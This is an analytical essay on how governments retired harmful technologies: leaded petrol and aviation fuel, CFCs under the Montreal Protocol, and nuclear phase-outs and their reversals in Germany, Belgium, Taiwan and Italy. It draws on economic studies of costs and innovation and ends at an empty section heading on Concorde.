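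Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using leaded petrol in 2006, and Algeria, the last country, stopped selling it in July 2021. The phase-out ended 47 years after the first American rules, although by 2002 the replacement had been on sale for decades and refiners knew how to make it. UNEP estimates that ending leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths and saves $2.45 trillion each year. These figures deserve some caution because they are modelled and UNEP ran the campaign.

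### Why small aircraft still use lead

The worldwide phase-out of leaded petrol covered only road vehicles. Many small aircraft with piston engines still burn a leaded petrol called 100LL. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2026), published a plan on 30 July to replace it by 2030. AVweb's *GAO Seeks Alaska Pilots' Input on Unleaded Avgas* explains that Alaska has until 2032 because remote communities there depend on these aircraft and many rural airports have only one fuel tank.

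Three high-octane unleaded fuels are candidates to replace 100LL. The FAA has approved one, G100UL, for all spark-ignition aeroplanes and another, 100R, for more than 1,600 aircraft models, while the third, UL100E, is still in testing. Europe's regulator extended its approvals of 100R in October, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe*. But the FAA has concluded that no candidate can simply replace 100LL everywhere. *FAA refines unleaded fuel transition framework*, published by AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that virtually every aircraft will need new labels and paperwork, and some may need new pistons or even a new engine. Nobody yet knows whether the three fuels mix safely. If they don't, airports will have to install separate tanks or the market will have to settle on one fuel, and an airport that invests before that happens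 may pick the wrong one.

Only 212 US airports sell any unleaded aviation petrol. AVweb's *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales* reports that the supplier at the city's Montgomery-Gibbs airport sold about 24 gallons of UL94, a lower-octane unleaded fuel, in two years, while sales of leaded fuel passed a million gallons. UL94 cannot replace the leaded fuel, 100LL, in every aircraft. It also costs more, averaging $7.87 a gallon at US self-service pumps in October against $6.82 for 100LL, according to AVweb's *Avgas Prices Rise for Fourth Straight Month*. San Diego is probably an extreme case. The National Academies' *Transitioning to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) reports that UL94 reached 21% of aviation petrol sales within 18 months at a Colorado airport whose board supported the change.

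Cars stopped using leaded petrol mostly because new vehicles that could not use it replaced old ones. Small aircraft have no catalytic converters to force that change, and General Aviation News (2026) points out that a new fuel has to meet the requirements of every aircraft ever manufactured. In 1974 the EPA made filling stations sell unleaded petrol. The National Academies' *Understanding the Transition to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026) describes a 2024 act of Congress that instead makes airports that already sold leaded fuel keep selling it until the end of 2030, or until they offer an approved replacement that suits nearly all piston aircraft. This rule protects pilots from losing their fuel but removes much of the pressure to switch. Ryan's *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap* (2026) reports that the FAA's deputy administrator called the current schedule aggressive.

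Drivers did not have to rebuild their engines to give up lead. Their fuel still prevented knock almost as well as before, and it cost them perhaps a cent or two more per gallon. The serious losses fell on the additive makers and on small refineries, many of which closed under this and other pressures. Leaded petrol is good evidence that governments can remove a harmful ingredient from a technology that nearly everyone uses, but much weaker evidence about whether people would give up driving itself.

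## CFCs: a treaty and the search for replacements

When governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), nobody had a replacement ready to sell for some of their main uses. This made CFCs a harder case than lead in petrol, because refiners already knew how to make fuel without lead when governments began to restrict it.

CFCs are molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. The first ones date from 1928, when refrigerators ran on gases that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs are neither, and they were cheap to make. They also evaporate at low temperatures, which makes them good coolants. Later uses included air conditioning, foams, fire protection, spray cans and the cleaning of microchips (Dugoua, 2023, *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*).

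CFCs hardly react with anything, so they last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Up there the light is strong enough to break the molecule and free a chlorine atom, which then destroys ozone in two steps:

$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \to ClO + O_2}$$

$$\mathrm{ClO + O \to Cl + O_2}$$

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can attack another ozone molecule, so a single atom can destroy thousands. A ring of strong winds over Antarctica, the polar vortex, traps very cold air each winter and spring. Clouds form in this air and speed up the destruction, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties. This creates the ozone hole, a region with very little ozone. Where ozone is thin, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, which causes skin cancer and cataracts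 and damages crops.

### From spray cans to a treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone in this way. Governments started with aerosol sprays, the easiest use to replace. The US Congress legislated in 1977 to end CFC aerosols by 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries also banned them. DuPont, a large American manufacturer of CFCs, removed the chemicals from its own sprays because it worried about its public image. Replacing CFCs in sprays took little research because a pump-action spray did the same job at little cost.

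In 1980 the EPA proposed to freeze the other uses of CFCs, but American industry blocked the proposal. Some manufacturers had started looking for substitutes in the late 1970s, but they gave up around 1981. They had estimated that substitutes would cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and they saw little sign of regulation. A refrigerator maker that switched alone would have paid more than its competitors for coolant and received only a tiny share of the benefit of protecting the ozone layer.

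In 1985 scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, about six months before scientists attributed the loss to CFCs. Dugoua's account, which draws on the memoir of the chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, suggests that the treaty owed a good deal to luck. Benedick thought the outcome was uncertain until the last minute. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled his own administration and approved the agreement. Britain, the main opponent in Europe, had just given up the presidency of the European Community, which left Germany, Denmark and Belgium to lead the European side.

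The original targets were modest. High-income countries had to cut CFCs by 50% by 1998, while poorer countries could keep using them for the time being. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 turned the cut into a complete ban and extended the treaty to more chemicals.

The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them, and threatened to ban imports of anything made using CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with them. A country could therefore not expect to profit by staying out and attracting the factories that members were closing. Each new member also shrank the market open to non-members, so membership had the increasing returns that usually protect an entrenched technology. The treaty also offered developing countries money through the Multilateral Fund. The World Meteorological Organization's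 *Expanding the Watch* describes how the fund helps them meet their obligations through projects run by UN agencies and the World Bank. The treaty is now one of the few that every country has ratified.

Production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade.

### Did the substitutes come first?

A popular explanation for this success is that substitutes already existed. Dugoua quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, so the treaty was largely in their interest. Benedick believed the treaty had pushed industry to find those alternatives. If Sunstein is right, CFCs, like leaded petrol, provide little evidence on whether governments can retire a technology before its replacement is ready.

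The disagreement is partly about what counts as having a substitute. Chemists had known the best candidates for decades, at least on paper and in the laboratory, because they could find them by replacing some of the chlorine in a CFC with hydrogen. CFC-12 has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon that manufacturers already produced on a large scale. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon with no chlorine. But for most of these molecules, which Dugoua calls new to the industry but not new to the world, nobody knew enough about their toxicity or their behaviour as coolants, and nobody had worked out how to make them cheaply in bulk or how to adapt the equipment.

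To find out when firms did that work, Dugoua searched about 2.6 million US patents and 1.8 million scientific articles from the 1970s to 2000 for mentions of 14 candidate molecules. At least one of the molecules appeared in 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles. There were few such patents and articles before 1987 and many more afterwards.

That pattern alone proves little, since chemists might have been patenting more of everything. Dugoua therefore compared the candidates with hazardous air pollutants, a group of industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. The basic calculation is

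$$\text{effect} = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (H_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{before}})$$

where $S$ is the average yearly number of documents per CFC substitute and $H$ the same for the comparison chemicals. Dugoua also adjusted for differences in what the documents were about. The comparison would fail if laboratories had simply moved their staff from one group of chemicals to the other, but 75% of the organisations that patented CFC substitutes had never patented anything on the pollutants. The US decided in 1990 to regulate these pollutants as well, so Dugoua stopped the comparison in 1992 for patents and 1995 for articles, before those rules could have much effect.

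By this method, the treaty increased patents on CFC substitutes by 400% and articles by 500%. A second method, which compares the substitutes with a weighted mix of the comparison chemicals, gives much smaller increases of about 135% and 180%. The lower figure for patents seems safer to rely on, and it is still a substantial effect, since it means patenting a little more than doubled.

Inventors responded to the treaty about as much as one would expect, given the large price rise it was likely to cause. An earlier study had estimated that merely holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. The lower figure, a 135% increase in patents, therefore works out to 0.14% to 0.27% more patents for each 1% rise in price, which is in the range other researchers have found for energy prices.

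Dugoua thinks the firms were not keeping finished substitutes secret until the treaty made them valuable, because firms with finished inventions would have rushed to patent them in 1987 and 1988, before a competitor did. Patents instead rose gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. Consumer pressure does not explain the increase well either, since patents rose about as much for molecules that were never used in consumer products.

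The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of the ozone hole. The comparison chemicals faced no similar scare in the late 1980s, and a firm that had read about the ozone hole might have expected its government to act even if the Montreal talks had failed. Patents from after 1990 may also reflect the London amendment more than the original treaty. The study does establish fairly well that most of the research came after governments had committed themselves to restrictions.

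DuPont's behaviour is compatible with this. The company decided to stop making CFCs only after the treaty, and it surely had commercial reasons. A firm with strong laboratories could expect to sell more expensive replacements to customers who could no longer buy CFCs, and the treaty bound its competitors to the same limits. Some American refiners had defended the limits on lead for much the same reason. But nobody could make that profit while CFCs were legal and cost a fraction of what the replacements did. Commercial interest therefore helps to explain why the industry stopped fighting regulation, but it does not show that the industry would have switched without regulation.

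### New chemicals and new processes

CFCs had no single substitute, and many users never needed a new chemical. Pump sprays replaced aerosols. Factories needed far less CFC once they used it more efficiently, or recovered and recycled it. Some electronics makers switched to cleaning with water, or to soldering methods that left nothing to clean off.

Other users could switch to a chemical already on sale, such as HCFC-22, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1988 for the foam in fast-food packaging. Refrigeration and air conditioning were the hardest uses to convert, because their machines depend on the exact temperatures and pressures at which the coolant evaporates and condenses. These uses needed new molecules and often new equipment, and their market was growing.

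This mixture made the 50% target much less ambitious than it sounds. Firms could make the cheap reductions first while they worked on the expensive ones. The mixture also helps with a puzzle in the theory of treaties. The economist Scott Barrett's models imply that countries sign environmental agreements only when complying is cheap, so the agreements change little. Dugoua replies that an agreement can itself lower the cost of complying.

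A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that cutting CFC use brings a benefit of $b$ per unit, and that once a country has cut a share $q$, the next unit costs $cq$ to cut, since countries make the cheap reductions first. It is worth cutting until $cq = b$, which gives

$$q = \frac{b}{c}$$

If $c = 2b$, governments will agree to a 50% cut. If firms' research to meet this target then halves $c$, a complete ban becomes worthwhile, though governments would have rejected it at the start.

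The timing was tighter than this suggests, because governments agreed on a complete ban in 1990, only about a year after the increase in patents became clear. They were probably relying on progress they expected as well as on products they could buy. That was reasonable for CFCs, since chemists knew roughly which molecules to try. It would be much riskier for a technology where nobody knows what a replacement would look like.

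### Replacing the replacements

HCFCs still contain chlorine. They damage ozone less than CFCs do, but enough that the treaty now requires countries to phase them out too. HFCs contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, some of them thousands of times stronger than carbon dioxide.

In October 2016 governments extended the treaty to HFCs in the Kigali Amendment. It commits countries to cut consumption by 80% by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), and could avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Of the treaty's 198 members, 176 have ratified the amendment.

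Coolants changed, in some uses more than once, but people kept their refrigerators and the use of refrigeration grew. The successive replacements show that a substitute can meet every requirement in the rules and still cause serious harm that the rules did not cover. When HFCs turned out to be a problem, governments could amend a treaty that worked, even though HFCs do not deplete ozone. It helped that the treaty already had regular meetings, reporting rules and a fund.

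That machinery needs continued funding. An expert panel estimated that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, and at least another $600 million for 2033–2035, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, down from a record $965 million for the previous three years. According to allAfrica, $335 million of the new budget is carried over from earlier funding. The shortfall may not stop the phase-down, but it makes it harder for poorer countries to meet their targets as their demand for cooling rises.

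### Exemptions and evasion

Asthma inhalers used CFCs to propel the medicine into the lungs. A new propellant had to be safe to breathe and work with each drug, and testing for both takes years. The treaty therefore let governments exempt uses that were essential for health and had no acceptable alternative, and inhalers became the best-known example. Drug companies worked on replacements in the meantime. In Dugoua's sample, the patent that other patents cite most often covers a spray that combines salbutamol, a common asthma drug, with the propellant HFC-134a. Inhaler makers eventually gave up CFCs, but the Kigali Amendment now restricts HFC-134a.

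Chemical companies may still make ozone-depleting substances as feedstocks, meaning raw materials for other chemicals. This exemption has lasted longer than the one for inhalers, and the use it covers is less visible. Governments allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5% of the feedstock would escape into the air. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) question that decision and argue that industrial emissions are holding back the ozone layer's recovery.

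Some producers also broke the rules. Atmospheric scientists noticed that the concentration of CFC-11, a gas used mainly to make foam, was falling more slowly than it would have if production had stopped. Air measurements pointed to eastern China as a major source. The Chinese authorities then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. This limited return of a retired chemical suggests that even after a worldwide ban, a familiar material can come back if it saves users money and they do not expect anyone to notice.

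Scientists noticed because CFCs escape into the air, where any country can measure them without the producer's permission. Few banned activities leave such evidence, and it is far from clear that AI use would. Even with air measurements, governments' reported emissions of another gas, HFC-23, still disagree with atmospheric estimates, and KT Press reports calls for better monitoring.

### What remains in the air and in buildings

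The treaty has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press. But CFCs made before production ended remain in old building insulation and landfills, which release them slowly (IT-Online, *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992*, 2025). Banning new uses of asbestos likewise leaves the old material in place. The Multilateral Fund is helping 127 developing countries list their stocks of used or unwanted substances and plan how to collect and destroy them.

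CFCs already in the air can also stay there for decades or longer. The quantity of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by only about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole. The UN's 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, as NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) announces. (NOAA is the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere.)

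The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this recovery. In 2025 it was among the smallest since the early 1990s. WMO (2026) calculates that the missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979, mainly because the polar vortex was unusually strong. It would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000, according to a NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, about a century after Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis.

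## Nuclear power: phase-outs and their reversals

Lead and CFCs were ingredients, so governments could remove them without taking away people's cars and refrigerators. Nuclear power stations are harder to retire because they supply an essential service on a large scale. Before 2011 they generated about a quarter of Germany's electricity. A grid has to match supply with demand at every moment, so other sources had to replace the reactors' output as soon as they stopped.

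Users, however, did not have to change anything. Electricity from coal runs the same appliances as electricity from a reactor, and coal and gas stations were already connected to the grid. The drawbacks of leaving nuclear power were easy to overlook because they came as dirtier air, higher fuel bills and more dependence on imported gas. Several governments later decided that these drawbacks were too great, so nuclear power also provides evidence about re-entry, the return of a technology after a government has retired it or decided to.

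### Germany's decisions

Germany opened its first nuclear stations in the 1960s and its last in 1989. Protesters gathered at planned sites from the 1970s, and opposition grew after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster reached much of the country. *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) describes the policy changes that followed. In 1998 the Social Democrats formed a government with the Greens, a party with roots in the anti-nuclear movement. Over the next two years it banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close all the existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition, which took office in 2009, extended the lives of the newest reactors, moving the last closure into the 2030s.

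An estimated 250,000 Germans protested in the days and weeks after the accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Merkel's government suspended the extension and on 15 March took eight of the seventeen reactors offline, at first only for testing. By May it had decided to keep those eight closed and to shut the other nine by 2022, much as the earlier plan had intended. Three of the nine closed in 2015, 2017 and 2019. The last plant closed in 2023, according to American University's Kogod School of Business.

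The four large companies that owned the reactors opposed the phase-out, but Jarvis and colleagues suggest two reasons why the companies did not fight it harder. If the reactors had stayed open, a tax on nuclear fuel would have taken much of their profit. The companies also owned many coal and gas stations, which earned more once the reactors closed. Across Germany, operating profits fell by $1.6 billion a year at nuclear plants and rose by about $0.7 billion a year at plants burning coal and lignite, a low-grade coal.

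### What generated the missing electricity

In the year after the first closures, Germany's reactors produced an average of about 5 gigawatt-hours less per hour than they had at similar levels of demand the year before. Hard coal replaced 2 to 3 gigawatt-hours of this, gas about 2, and lignite about 1 when demand was low.

This comparison is less reliable over longer periods. Between 2011 and 2015 coal became cheaper and gas more expensive, so power companies would have burned more coal even with the reactors running. To separate the two effects, Jarvis and colleagues needed to estimate what each power station would have done without the phase-out.

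They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, on about 4.5 million records of hourly output from 2015 to 2017. From demand, weather, fuel costs and the availability of other plants, the model predicted how hard each station would run. They treated each border connection as another power station, with negative output when Germany exported. They then ran the model twice for every hour from 2010 to 2017. In the second run they assumed that the closed reactors had stayed open and produced 80% of their capacity on average, which left less demand for the other stations to meet. For station $i$ in hour $t$, the effect of the phase-out is

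$$\Delta_{it} = \hat{Y}_{it}^{\text{phase-out}} - \hat{Y}_{it}^{\text{no phase-out}}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is predicted output. When they tested the model on data it had not seen, its predictions explained 61% of the variation in hourly output and 93% of the variation in yearly averages. The yearly figure matters more here, because the costs come from adding up many hours. The method has no standard errors, though, so it is hard to say how precise the results are.

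| Source of electricity | Average change per year due to the phase-out | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | −53.2 TWh | −38% |
| Hard coal | +28.5 TWh | +32% |
| Net imports | +10.2 TWh | +37% |
| Gas | +8.3 TWh | +26% |

That leaves about 6 TWh, presumably mostly from lignite. Germany was a net exporter of electricity throughout these years, so the increase in net imports means it exported less than it would have with the reactors running.

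The Energy Transition blog post *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) defends the phase-out, arguing that Germany cut emissions most in electricity, the sector where it was closing reactors. It calls the objection that Germany should have closed coal plants first "revisionist history". The observed figures fit this account. Between 2010 and 2017, Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled, from 52.1 to 112.5 gigawatts, while coal output stayed roughly constant.

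But this reply compares Germany with its own past. To measure the phase-out's effect, we have to compare Germany with a Germany that kept its reactors, where the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal. The reply would be stronger if Germany had built the extra wind and solar power because it was closing reactors. There is some evidence that it did, since the government raised its 2020 renewable target from 30% to 35% of electricity after the 2011 decision. Jarvis and colleagues therefore also tested a counterfactual with 30 TWh less renewable electricity by 2017. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) reports that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

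### What the phase-out cost

In a working paper, Jarvis and colleagues estimate that the phase-out cost Germany $12 billion a year in 2017 dollars. Deaths from air pollution make up $8.7 billion of this. They calculate that the extra sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles from burning coal killed more than 1,100 people a year, and they value each death at $7.9 million. The phase-out also added 36.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or $1.8 billion at $50 a tonne. The remaining $1.5 billion or so is presumably the extra cost of producing and importing electricity. Wholesale electricity prices rose by only 3.9%.

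The number of deaths is the most important part of the estimate and one of the less certain. Jarvis and colleagues derived it from power stations' reported emissions and earlier research on the harm those emissions do. As a check, they used readings from air-pollution monitors near the stations and estimated damages of $4.3 billion a year, about half their first estimate. They call the two results "remarkably consistent", which seems generous, although we would expect a lower figure from the second method because it counts only people living within 20 kilometres of a station.

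*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis 2022), the peer-reviewed version of the study, gives a lower and wider range for the total cost, €3 billion to €8 billion a year. It uses data up to 2019 and still attributes most of the cost to air pollution. This range is safer to cite than the $12 billion figure.

Closing reactors also reduces the risk of an accident. Estimates of what Fukushima will cost over forty years go up to $750 billion. Ignoring nuclear waste, a phase-out that costs $12 billion a year would pay for itself if it prevented an accident that expensive about once every 60 years. At the lowest published estimate of the phase-out's cost, preventing one in roughly two centuries would be enough. Jarvis and colleagues think that anyone who expects accidents to be that frequent or that costly greatly overestimates the danger. But an expected cost treats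 a small chance of a catastrophe as equal to a steady loss of the same average size, and voters may reasonably disagree.

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests this is partly because a nuclear accident is visible, while a death from air pollution is hard to trace to a particular power station. Stephen Jarvis said in Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power* that most of the debate had been about prices and carbon emissions, with air pollution "a second order consideration at best". Unlike the end of leaded petrol, which made the air cleaner for bystanders, the nuclear phase-out made it dirtier, at least during these years, and they hardly noticed.

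Other researchers disagree about how large the damage was and how long it lasted. *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?* compares Germany with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries. At first, Germany's emissions from fossil fuels fell more slowly than the control's, mainly because of coal. The gap then narrowed as renewables grew, and by 2023 it had disappeared. These findings are compatible with those of Jarvis and colleagues, whose data end earlier. The closing of the gap suggests that the damage was temporary, although it does not remove the carbon dioxide already emitted or undo the earlier deaths.

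A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, attributes 5,800 deaths and 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases to the phase-out. If these totals cover 2011 to 2023, the deaths come to fewer than 500 a year. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the environmental campaign group WePlanet, estimates 950 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026, on the basis that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity until 2023. This estimate is probably too high, because Jarvis and colleagues found that gas and trade with other countries replaced about a third of the lost electricity.

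All these estimates are for a wealthy country that lost a large source of electricity and replaced it, at a cost its citizens either accepted or did not notice. Germany could do this because it had spare power stations. It had 172 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2010, and the eight reactors it stopped in March 2011 accounted for about 5% of that.

### Governments that changed their minds

Belgium has seven reactors and once planned to close them all by 2025. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 caused an energy crisis, and the following year the government agreed with the owner, the French company Engie, to keep two reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, running until 2035. The other five closed between 2022 and 2025. In April 2026, with a war in the Middle East driving up energy prices, a new government announced talks on buying all seven. The Brussels Times' *Belgium set to nationalise Engie's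 nuclear reactors* reports that Engie stopped all dismantling work for the duration of the talks.

The Belgian government and Engie missed deadlines for a nuclear takeover deal at the start of October and on 4 November, and the next is 12 December. Prime Minister Bart De Wever has prepared draft laws to take the plants without Engie's agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *Bart De Wever threatens to force nationalisation of Belgium's nuclear power plants* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal* (2026) reports that even if the state buys the plants, only two reactors, and possibly a third, may be suitable for a longer life, and the state would also take on the cost of decommissioning and waste. A former head of Belgium's nuclear research centre advised ministers to put offshore wind first.

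Taiwan completed its phase-out and began to reverse it almost immediately. After Fukushima, protests led the government to seal an unfinished fourth nuclear plant in 2014. The Democratic Progressive Party took power in 2016, promised a "nuclear-free homeland" by 2025, and closed the three working plants one after another. The last reactor, at Maanshan on the south coast, stopped on 17 May 2025. Nuclear power had made up 19% of Taiwan's energy mix in 2011. Fossil fuels filled much of the gap, and renewables supplied only 13% of electricity in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan could re-start No. 3 nuclear plant in 2028* (2026).

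Taiwan now gets most of its electricity from imported gas and coal, which makes it vulnerable to a blockade. In a US think tank's war game cited by a lawmaker, a Chinese blockade exhausted the island's gas in 10 days and its coal in seven weeks. The month the last reactor stopped, the legislature changed the law to let operators apply to run their plants for another 20 years. Three months later, 74.2% of voters in a referendum supported restarting the Maanshan plant, but the referendum failed because the 4.3 million votes in favour fell short of the required 5 million, according to Focus Taiwan's *Pingtung seeks full safeguards before Maanshan nuclear plant restart* (2026). In March 2026, President Lai Ching-te, whose own party had closed the plants, nevertheless announced that the process of restarting two of them had begun. In October, business groups asked him to speed it up. By then the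 state power company, Taipower, had spent over NT$70 billion (about $2.15 billion) more on gas than it would have at prewar prices, according to *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026).

Italy has been without nuclear power for much longer. It had four reactors before a referendum in 1987 effectively ended the programme, and voters rejected nuclear power again in 2011. On 23 September 2026 the Senate voted by 81 to 51, with seven abstentions, for a law that allows its return. The energy minister said the vote completed a process that began three years earlier, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). The law does not authorise any reactors. It gives the government 12 months to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, and provides for an independent regulator, according to The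 Straits Times' *Italian Parliament backs Meloni’s plan to restart nuclear power*.

After Italy closed its own reactors, it still imported a good deal of nuclear electricity from neighbours such as France. A country can give up a technology more easily when others keep it, but this advantage would disappear if every country gave it up at once.

Japan shut down its reactors after Fukushima and has since restarted some of them. Jarvis and colleagues cite research by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), which found that after the shutdown electricity prices rose, people used less energy, and considerably more of them died during very cold weather. Some of the harm in Japan therefore came from people using less electricity because it was more expensive, whereas in Germany the main harm came from the fuels that replaced nuclear power.

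Expensive or insecure fuel imports increased support for the reversals in Belgium, Taiwan and Italy. Governments risk depending on such imports when they close a power source without building enough to replace it. In *From terminating to transforming*, Rinscheid, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2021) argue that a phase-out pursued in isolation may fail or be reversed, and they give Sweden's nuclear phase-out as an example. They recommend combining phase-outs with policies that support innovation, and timing them so that one dependence does not replace another, as happened when some countries moved from coal to gas. In the model of lock-in, an outside change such as a war that raises gas prices can undo a retirement.

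### What a closed plant needs in order to reopen

Reopening a reactor takes much longer than repealing a phase-out law, and the physical condition of the plant usually matters most. Once workers start removing equipment during decommissioning, a restart can become extremely expensive and require laborious feasibility studies, according to Mediafax's Romanian summary of a Financial Times article. At Tihange 1, which Belgian officials reportedly consider one of the best candidates for a restart, workers were due to remove important control equipment within weeks when the government and Engie halted the work.

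Equipment left in place also ages. Taipower examined its three closed plants and concluded that it could submit restart plans for Maanshan and for Kuosheng, which had closed in 2023. It ruled out Jinshan, whose two reactors had gone out of service in 2018 and 2019, because the equipment had aged severely. The three plants had the same owner and fell under the same law, so the comparison is fairly good. But Jinshan was also Taiwan's oldest nuclear plant, and some of the damage may date from before it closed.

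The operator also needs a licence. Maanshan's two reactors stopped in 2024 and 2025 because their 40-year licences had expired, and without the change in the law they could not have reopened, whatever their condition. Taipower applied for a renewal in March 2026, and the regulator approved its restart plan on 24 September after three rounds of review and 589 comments. The plant still cannot run until Taipower has inspected the equipment and assessed its ageing, radiation safety and earthquake resistance, and the regulator has checked the results, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). The economics minister expects a restart in 2028 at the earliest. Anti-nuclear groups think Taipower may need two to five years before the next review can begin, according to UA.News' *Taiwan regulator approves Maanshan nuclear plant restart plan*. They also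 argue that a renewed licence requires a formal environmental assessment, which the environment ministry denies, and the dispute could go to court.

Shortages of fuel, staff and suppliers can cause further delays. Manufacturers make fuel to suit a particular type of reactor, and an operator preparing to close has little reason to order more. Experienced operators retire or find other jobs, and firms that made spare parts may move into other markets. Bento, Nuñez-Jimenez and Kittner (2025), in *Decline processes in technological innovation systems*, call this loss of money, skills and suppliers "resource demobilization" and count it among four processes that drive a technology's decline. The others are loss of public legitimacy, shrinking demand, and growing expectations that the technology has no future. These processes reinforce one another. For example, few people will train for an occupation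 that the government has promised to abolish, and Kulveit and colleagues expect much the same of occupations threatened by AI. Belgium is trying to limit the loss by including Engie's nuclear staff in the purchase, and Taiwan has hired Westinghouse, an American reactor company, to check Maanshan's generators.

Lastly, reversing a phase-out requires the owner to agree or the state to take its place. Taiwan's government already owned Taipower, so it did not have to buy anything. Engie wanted to leave the nuclear business and concentrate on gas and renewables, so the phase-out suited it. It has repeatedly warned that restarting the closed reactors would be difficult, slow and expensive, according to European Pravda's *Бельгия планирует взять под свой контроль атомные реакторы французского энергогиганта* (2026). The warning may well be correct, but Engie has an interest in leaving, and a government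 that has let its own nuclear experts go would find it harder to check the claim.

### How time changes the choice

A long phase-out gives a country time to build replacements. Germany needed that time, if the synthetic-control study is right that its extra emissions took until 2023 to disappear. But a 20-year plan also has to survive several elections and probably at least one energy crisis. Germany's first plan lasted about a decade before a new government weakened it, and Germany restored it only after a disaster in Japan. Belgium's plan failed for its last two reactors when gas became expensive. Deschenes notes that South Korea also paused its phase-out over energy security. A phase-out can therefore become politically harder to complete over time, even as new replacements make it technically easier.

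The physical condition of the plants also makes a phase-out harder to reverse as time passes. Shortly after a closure, a government can still tell workers to leave the equipment in place. A year or two later, restarting a plant can require several years of inspections and repairs, as at Maanshan. After seven or eight years, the equipment may be beyond repair, as Taipower concluded at Jinshan. After almost forty years, Italy needs new reactors, new rules and a new regulator.

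Starting again is also expensive. Italy wants small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, but no such design is yet commercially proven at scale in Europe. *Italy’s parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026) reports industry estimates of €3 billion to €6 billion for a single 300-megawatt unit, or €10 million to €20 million per megawatt, excluding grid connection. An adviser at the Italian think tank ECCO expects the new rules to reveal how few private investors are interested. In polls, a narrow majority of Italians support nuclear power, but most oppose a plant near their homes. Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from the four reactors it closed.

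A government that is unsure about closing a nuclear plant could pay to keep it intact for a few years. Belgium is now doing something similar, since it will compensate Engie for decommissioning costs already incurred while the talks continue. Keeping the choice open also makes planning harder. The Belgian grid operator, Elia, is planning its high-voltage network for 2028 to 2038 without knowing which reactors will be running, and the uncertainty may affect talks on a new power cable to Britain.

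## Concorde: giving up a capability without replacing it

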